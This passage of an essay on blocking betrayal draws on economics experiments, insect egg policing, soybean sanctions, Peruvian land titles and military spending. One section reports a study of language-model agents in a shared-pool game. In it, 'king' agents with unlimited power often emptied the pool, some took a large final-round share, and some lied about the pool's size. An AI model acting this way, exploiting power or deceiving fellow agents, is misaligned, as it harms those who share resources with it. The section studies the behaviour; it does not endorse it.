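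This result gives reason to doubt that people will remain peaceful out of habit after their protection is removed. But the players had little chance to build trust. They couldn't talk, they didn't know who had stolen from whom, and cooperation is harder to sustain in a group of ten than in a pair. Two people who had come to value their trade while protected from theft might still have refused to deal with a cheat after the protection ended.

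The result also shows how hard it is to judge a defence by the peace it produces. At 80%, an observer would have seen ten people producing and might have thought the protection excessive. The temptation became visible only when the government reduced the protection.

### Unequal starting points

Duffy and Kim also summarise an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) that tested the paradox of power, the theory that the poorer side fights harder and so narrows the gap. People in pairs divided their resources between producing goods and taking a larger share of the pair's total output. Some met their partner once and others repeatedly. They could block an attempt to take more only by putting more of their own resources into taking.

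When the experimenters made this spending more effective, people produced less. Under some of the rules, the two players' incomes also ended up more equal than their starting resources, so the paradox appeared with real people in at least those cases.

Conflict instead increased inequality in Reddmann and colleagues' experiment, where attackers pulled further ahead when production was hard. The main difference is that both players could take from each other in the earlier experiment, while only one could attack in the later one. Who can attack whom is a better predictor of whether a block will help the poor than who is richer.

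### Small stakes and short games

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, the average game lasted about three rounds. Duffy and Kim's volunteers played for 75 minutes and were paid about $30. Games like these can show how people respond to an incentive they understand, but the games leave out several dangers from the theory described earlier.

The most serious limitation of these experiments is that no loss was permanent. A producer who lost everything in one of Duffy and Kim's rounds began the next with as much time as before, and beaten defenders in De Dreu and colleagues' contests also started afresh. Nobody could ruin a rival or use the proceeds of one attack to win the next, so the experiments can't show whether patient players would attack to gain a lasting advantage.

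Rare failures are also hard to study this way. If a defence fails once in every thousand attempts, and ten people each test it in all 30 rounds of a session, there is a 74% chance that it never fails. The experimenters and the players would probably see perfect security. People's behaviour in that session would provide little evidence of how they would treat a defence that protected their life savings for decades.

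Experimenters also simulate patience by varying the chance that another round will follow a minute later. Someone who responds sensibly to that chance may still be unwilling to give something up now for safety ten years away. A volunteer who risks a few dollars on a stranger's honesty might not risk a house, though larger stakes could make people think more carefully before they betray.

### Language models with unequal power

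Researchers can run experiments with language models for more rounds without paying participants, and they can let damage carry over from one round to the next. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a game where four agents, all run by the same model, share a pool of $120. The agents choose how much to take in each of up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses for good if less than $12 remains.

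Each $3 that an agent takes earns it $1 privately and reduces the shared payoff by $0.75 for every agent, including itself. It therefore gains $0.25 while the other three lose $2.25 between them. An agent can punish another only indirectly, by taking more in later rounds, which also hurts agents that behaved well.

Borah compared four sets of rules. In the equal version, all agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it.

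The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Compared with the equal version, it fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The only difference between the boss and the king is that the boss has a limit on what it can take, so removing the limit more than doubled the fall in survival. The limit is a form of blocking because it makes it impossible for the stronger player to take more.

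Unlimited power often hurt the king too. The table compares one agent's average earnings in the equal game with all four agents' combined earnings in the king version.

| Model | Average for one agent under equal power | Total for all four agents with a king |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $258 | $42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $230 | $62 |
| GPT-5 | $231 | $185 |
| o4-mini | $153 | $54 |

Even if the king had received every dollar in the last column, it would have earned less on average than an ordinary agent under equal power, so the king would have earned more under a rule that limited its power.

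The models could usually identify restraint as the better strategy. On a separate test, all six models that Borah examined chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every question of another test, yet in games with a king its pool always collapsed in the first round. Models that could identify the better strategy did not reliably follow it, which is a problem for theories that predict a strong player will cooperate once cooperation serves its interests.

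Some kings did hold back, and the pools of GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash survived every run in which the king couldn't lie. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. The models knew when the game would end, and the theory of repeated games predicts that a self-interested player would take a large share in the last round. When the king could lie about the pool, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 60%.

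Borah ran each model only five times under each set of rules, so one unusual run changes a model's survival rate by 20 percentage points. The overall pattern across eleven models is more reliable than the ranking of any two. Stronger models have appeared since, but they wouldn't necessarily show more restraint. GPT-5, for example, is newer than GPT-4o, and its pool never survived with a king.

Borah based the rules on an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) with 280 people in groups of four. According to Borah, unequal power alone also made the human groups cooperate less. GPT-4o's kings behaved most like the human ones, while smaller models took three to four times as much. The comparison is rough because the people played only once. The smaller models took more even though they had future income to protect and the human kings did not.

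Giving the weaker agents a way to punish might not solve the problem. Borah describes experiments by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to reason at length tended to avoid paying to punish others and contributed less to the group. A rule that depends on punishment will protect agents poorly if they are unwilling to punish.

A lower limit would be more dependable in Borah's game. The $30 limit allows each agent to take twice its sustainable share, so four agents can empty the pool in one round even if none of them is a king. If the limit were $15, they could take at most $60 between them, however greedy or short-sighted they were, and the other $60 would grow back to $120. Borah didn't test this limit. In a real fishery, someone would also have to know the sustainable catch and be able to enforce it against the strongest boat.

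## Evidence from animals, households and states

Players in laboratory experiments risk a few dollars and start afresh each round. Outside the laboratory, animals can lose their offspring, households their homes, and states their territory. But nobody assigns protection from betrayal at random there, so researchers who compare protected and unprotected groups have to consider how else the groups differ.

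### How insect colonies stop workers from breeding

In many species of ant, bee and wasp, the workers have functioning ovaries but don't lay eggs. Since an unfertilised egg develops into a male, a worker could have sons and have the colony raise them. Nestmates often destroy the eggs that workers do lay. Biologists call this "policing", or "worker policing" when other workers do it.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee to find out whether policing explains why so few workers lay eggs. They measured policing by how well workers' eggs survive relative to the queen's. In honeybees, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. The queen's eggs are an important baseline because more than half of them disappeared too. A worker's egg was only about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen's, which makes policing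 about 98.5% effective.

To estimate how many workers try to lay, they used the share with active ovaries. The table shows six of the ten species.

| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness among workers | Active ovaries, queen present | Active ovaries, queen lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wasp | 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 0.68 | 2.8% | 11.6% |
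| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 0.62 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 72.3% | 0.58 | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 0.75 | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across the ten species, fewer workers try to lay eggs where policing is more effective (correlation −0.94). The paper wasp is far from the rest on both measures, but without it the correlation between the plain percentages is still about −0.7.

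Blocking is not quite perfect even in honeybees. Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs, but only 0.13% of adult males are workers' sons.

Natural selection can make wasps behave as if they had calculated whether an egg is worth laying. If workers' eggs almost never survive, a worker passes on more of her genes by helping to raise the queen's offspring. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) shows that policing can entirely remove the incentive to act selfishly, as a good enough lock does in the theft game.

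Destroying an egg blocks the betrayal before the colony uses food to raise a larva, and the worker who laid it can go back to work. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) explain in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* that policing can also mean attacking the worker. An attack is closer to punishment, unless it interrupts her before she lays.

### Relatedness as a rival explanation

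Workers might also hold back because they are helping close relatives. A worker who has no sons still passes on genes through the brothers and sisters she helps to raise, more so if they are closely related to her. If so, the most closely related workers should lay the least.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks found the opposite in colonies with a queen. Of the ten species, paper wasp workers are the most closely related and lay the most eggs. Honeybee workers are the least related, because their queen mates with many males, and they hardly ever lay. The theory of policing explains this by noting that a worker gains less from a less related nestmate's sons, so she has more reason to destroy the nestmate's eggs.

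Policing stops in colonies that have lost their queen, and workers there lay less when they are more closely related, with a correlation of −0.79. Relatedness therefore restrains workers, but policing has a stronger effect in colonies with a queen. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think that close kinship was probably needed for worker behaviour to evolve, and that policing is now the main reason workers don't breed.

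The change after a queen's death is a less convincing measure of what policing achieves. The share of workers with active ovaries rises greatly in honeybees, barely rises in Saxon wasps and falls in paper wasps. A colony without a queen also can't produce new workers, so a worker has less to lose by neglecting her duties. The honeybee figure comes from 31 days after the queen was removed, when laying was at its peak.

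Another possibility is that workers lay less in species where queens are much larger than workers, because those workers are less able to breed. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found no significant link between laying and the size difference, but the correlation was −0.60, and ten species are too few to rule out a link.

They present their result as evidence that better law enforcement can reduce antisocial behaviour, which they say is notoriously hard to show in human societies. The result supports the idea that blocking betrayal changes incentives, but it provides little evidence of how quickly people would respond, since the insects' behaviour evolved over many generations.

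### How soybeans punish bacteria

Soybean roots have small swellings, called nodules, that house bacteria. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that converted no nitrogen could live off the nitrogen the others supply. This is betrayal by withholding, and the plant can't block it because it can't make bacteria convert nitrogen.

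Biologists tested how soybeans respond to cheating by forcing some of their bacteria to cheat. They replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. They used the same strain throughout and chose at random which nodules got which gas, so differences between strains can't explain the results.

Bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen had about half the normal reproductive success, whether the researchers treated a whole plant, half of its roots or a single nodule. Within 48 hours, the affected nodules let in less oxygen, which suggests that the plant punishes bacteria by restricting their oxygen supply.

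Plants punish bacteria more severely for fixing less nitrogen. Kiers (2006) allowed bacteria to fix about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential and found that those that fixed more also reproduced more. Sanctions were harsher when the plants could also get nitrogen from added nitrate. The plant resembles the strong neighbour in the earlier models, who has less reason to treat a partner well if he can get the same goods elsewhere.

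Cheating bacteria persist even when their legume hosts punish them. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that they may escape punishment by sharing nodules with better partners. DNA tests showed that mixed nodules are common in wild annual lupines, which are also legumes. If a plant can punish only a whole nodule, it harms the cooperative bacteria there along with the cheats, and a nodule that supplies an intermediate amount of nitrogen gets only a partial sanction.

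The soybean experiments are unusual in this field because the researchers assigned the cheating at random. The experiments didn't vary whether the plants could punish, so they show that plants penalise cheats but not how much cheating the penalty prevents. A comparison of fig species gives some evidence on that. Fig wasps lay their eggs in figs and normally pollinate them, and some fig species drop unpollinated figs with the larvae inside. Wasps pollinate more often in the species that drop unpollinated figs most readily.

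### Enforcement across living things

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) include the fig comparison among many examples of enforcement in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*. They count a response as enforcement if it evolved at least partly because it limits selfishness among cooperating partners. They found examples at every level of life, from genes in a genome to partnerships between species.

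Their definition covers blocking, removing the gain and punishing, which the following table separates.

| Cheating | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A gene copies itself around the genome at the body's expense | The cell silences the gene | Blocking |
| A worker honeybee lays eggs | Other workers destroy the eggs | Blocking |
| An insect takes nectar without pollinating | The flower's shape keeps it from the nectar | Blocking |
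| A stingless bee larva develops into a queen when the colony needs workers | Workers kill the new queen | Removing the gain |
| A fig wasp lays eggs without pollinating | The tree drops the fig and the larvae die | Removing the gain |
| A cleaner fish bites the fish it is cleaning | The client avoids that cleaner's station | Punishing |
| A young fairy-wren stops helping at the nest | The breeding male punishes it | Punishing |
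| Soybean bacteria supply no nitrogen | The plant restricts their oxygen | Punishing |

In all three examples of blocking, the block stops a cheat from taking something. When a partner withholds help, as the fig wasp, the fairy-wren and the soybean bacteria do, the other side responds afterwards. This fits the earlier distinction between taking and withholding.

In bees, blocking betrayal can waste much less than killing the betrayers afterward. In some stingless bees, larvae control their own development, and about a fifth of the females become queens. The workers kill these queens, so the colony gets no work from bees it has fed. Honeybee workers avoid this waste by raising queens in special cells and controlling which larvae develop there.

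Enforcement takes fewer resources when one party is much more powerful, according to Ågren and colleagues. The bobtail squid, for example, selects bacteria that produce light for it and eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour among them, even though it acquires new bacteria in every generation. But a strong partner that makes a weak one cooperate doesn't have to cooperate in return. Ågren and colleagues note that a selfish host also benefits from choosing cooperative partners. Policing by the stronger side can therefore produce a lot of cooperation without giving the weaker side a fair share.

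The review can't show what proportion of cooperation depends on enforcement, because it covers only cases where biologists have looked for enforcement. Enforcement is also hard to see when it works. A piece of DNA called the P element spread through American fruit flies, which evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. Biologists can see its harmful effects by crossing those flies with flies that lack it. Observers who studied only flies that silence the P element might have thought there was no conflict.

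Some biologists objected that the term "enforcement" was misleading and that the review neglected the difference between helping and harming. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected both objections. A broad definition is reasonable for showing that many species restrain cheats, but it is less useful for deciding how to restrain them, because destroying an egg and cutting off a partner's oxygen have different drawbacks and work in different conditions.

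### Land titles in Peru

Families without legal title to their homes may need to keep someone at home to guard the property. Economists call work that protects property or enforces rules "guard labour". A family's guard labour takes time that its members could spend earning money, but unlike a soldier's pay, this loss doesn't appear in any budget.

Between 1996 and 2003, the Peruvian government gave property titles to more than 1.2 million urban households. Field (2007), in *Entitled to Work*, used this programme to study how secure ownership affects work. The programme reached some places earlier than others, and some households had little to gain from it because they already had strong ownership rights. She used both facts to separate the effect of the titles from other differences between places.

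Suppose, for example, that untitled families work 95 hours a week in districts still waiting for the programme, while similar families who have just received titles in other districts work 105. Some of the 10-hour difference might come from better jobs in the second group of districts. If families who have always had titles also work 3 hours more in those districts than in the waiting ones, the programme's estimated effect is the remaining 7 hours.

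Field found that titles substantially increased hours worked. Former squatters, especially women, could take jobs elsewhere instead of staying home to guard their land. In a 2002 draft of the paper, she also estimated that titles reduced the probability of child labour by 28%. Adults who no longer have to stay home can earn money a child might otherwise have had to earn.

Field (2005) found that property titles also raised the rate of housing renovation by more than two thirds. She attributes the increase to a lower threat of eviction rather than easier borrowing, because families paid for most of the extra renovation without credit. This is the counterpart of Hobbes's argument that people don't build what they expect to lose.

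The comparison would be misleading if something else had changed only for squatters, and only where the programme had arrived. For instance, a new bus line there that served mainly squatter settlements could also have increased squatters' working hours. Field's method removes the effect of anything that changed equally for titled and untitled families, but it would not remove the effect of such a bus line.

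A title also differs from a wall in that it protects a family only if officials and courts respect it. The study is therefore better evidence about how people act when they feel secure than about any particular form of blocking. It also doesn't show whether neighbours cooperated more.

Secure land may affect farmers differently. Nakasone, in *The impact of land titling on labor allocation*, points out that rural titles have two opposite effects on where people work. Farmers need to spend less time guarding their land, which frees them to work elsewhere, but they also have more reason to stay and improve it. A farming family could therefore benefit from greater security without spending more time in outside jobs.

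### What conflict costs

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that economists give too little attention to what people spend on fighting, threatening and guarding. They compare this spending with the losses that taxes and trade barriers cause by discouraging useful work and exchange. They put the estimated losses at about 0.5% to 2.5% of national income for taxes and no more than 0.2% for trade barriers. World military spending alone was about 2.3% of world income in 2023.

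Actual conflict costs much more. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the following estimates:

| Conflict | Estimated economic effect |
|---|---|
| Civil wars, average across countries | 9.1% loss of income in one study and an annual loss of 17.5% of income per person in another |
| Terrorism in the Basque region, 1980s and 1990s | About 10% loss of income per person |
| More intense mafia activity in two regions of southern Italy, 1975–2007 | 16% loss of income per person |
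| Peace in Northern Ireland | House prices 1.3% to 3.5% higher on average, and 5.9% to 16.6% higher in places like Belfast |

These figures support the claim that conflict is expensive, but most of them come from places with serious violence. In a peaceful rich country, military spending of 1% or 2% of income is about as large as the higher estimates of the cost of taxes. The comparison also includes all military spending, even the part that deters attack, but for taxes it includes only the economic harm and not what the government spends the money on.

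Ending a conflict also differs from blocking attacks. Northern Ireland's house prices can be used to estimate what peace was worth to buyers, but not how much of that peace came from better protection and how much from political agreement.

Ordinary crime adds to the cost. California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65% of what it spent on higher education. Prison punishes people and also blocks them from burgling houses while they are inside. If locks reduced both attempted and successful burglaries, the state would save some of this money, but it would have to pay for the locks.

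Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite evidence that conflict between two countries is three times as likely when only one has oil and the oil is very near the border as when neither has any. Oil near a border is both valuable and relatively easy to seize, so this result can't separate the effect of a larger prize from the effect of easier seizure.

Evidence from Colombia comes closer to isolating the effect of temptation. Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. World markets set the price, so local conditions such as poor policing can't explain why it rose. The result fits the theft game's prediction that a larger prize needs stronger protection. A similar test of blocking would need protection to improve for an outside reason while the prize stayed the same.

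### Attack and defence between states

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states cooperate more easily when defence has the advantage over attack, and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage, a state that wrongly trusts its neighbour loses less, so states can wait to see what their neighbours do instead of striking first. If states can tell the weapons apart, a state can also protect itself without frightening others, for example by building forts, which can't cross a border, instead of tanks.

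Jervis's argument fits the model in which blocking reduces the trust that players need to cooperate. Recognisable weapons help less in Fearon's model of arming, because states still overspend when their rivals are reassured.

Testing Jervis's claim requires measuring whether attack or defence has the advantage. This is difficult because the same weapon can serve either. An anti-aircraft missile, for example, can protect a city or an advancing army. A weapon's value also depends on terrain, training and what the other side has. Judging the balance by who won the last war makes the reasoning circular, because an attack that failed through bad leadership would look like evidence that defence is strong.

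Military budgets don't settle the question either. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, reports that South Korea's deterrence plan combines missile defence to block attacks, pre-emptive strikes, and retaliation to punish attacks in a single programme. Japan is buying long-range missiles for what it calls "counterstrike", but it could also use them to attack first. Russia has bought many more drones during its invasion of Ukraine, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles, but its total spending on them doesn't show whether drones favour the invader or the defender.

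World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, reaching $2,887 billion, according to SIPRI. That was 2.5% of world income, or about $352 per person. Governments could save all of this only if perfect blocking cost nothing and armies had no other use. In practice they would save less, because they would still pay for defences and might want armies for bargaining or for fighting rebels at home.

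The total benefit could still be larger than $2,887 billion, because military budgets don't include the lives and buildings that wars destroy. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that official figures may omit intelligence work and the long-term care of veterans.

Switzerland spends 0.8% of its national income on its armed forces. If the world spent that share, the total would be about $920 billion, nearly $2 trillion less than in 2025. But Switzerland has mountains, wealth and peaceful neighbours, so its low spending doesn't prove that good defences alone would let other countries spend as little.

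Algeria and Morocco are more typical rivals. Algeria spends 8.8% of its income on its military, and SIPRI says that long-standing tensions between the two countries, especially over Western Sahara, largely drive military spending in both. Better defences or an agreement over the territory might let both spend less, but their budgets don't show which would save more.

Countries buy more protection when they feel threatened, much as people fit stronger locks after a burglary. Comparing countries by military spending can therefore make protection look harmful, as if armies caused invasions. Ukraine's military spending rose from 3.7% of national income in 2016 to about 40% in 2025, mostly because it had been invaded and was fighting a full-scale war. Poland's share rose from 1.9% to 4.5% over the same period without a war on its territory.
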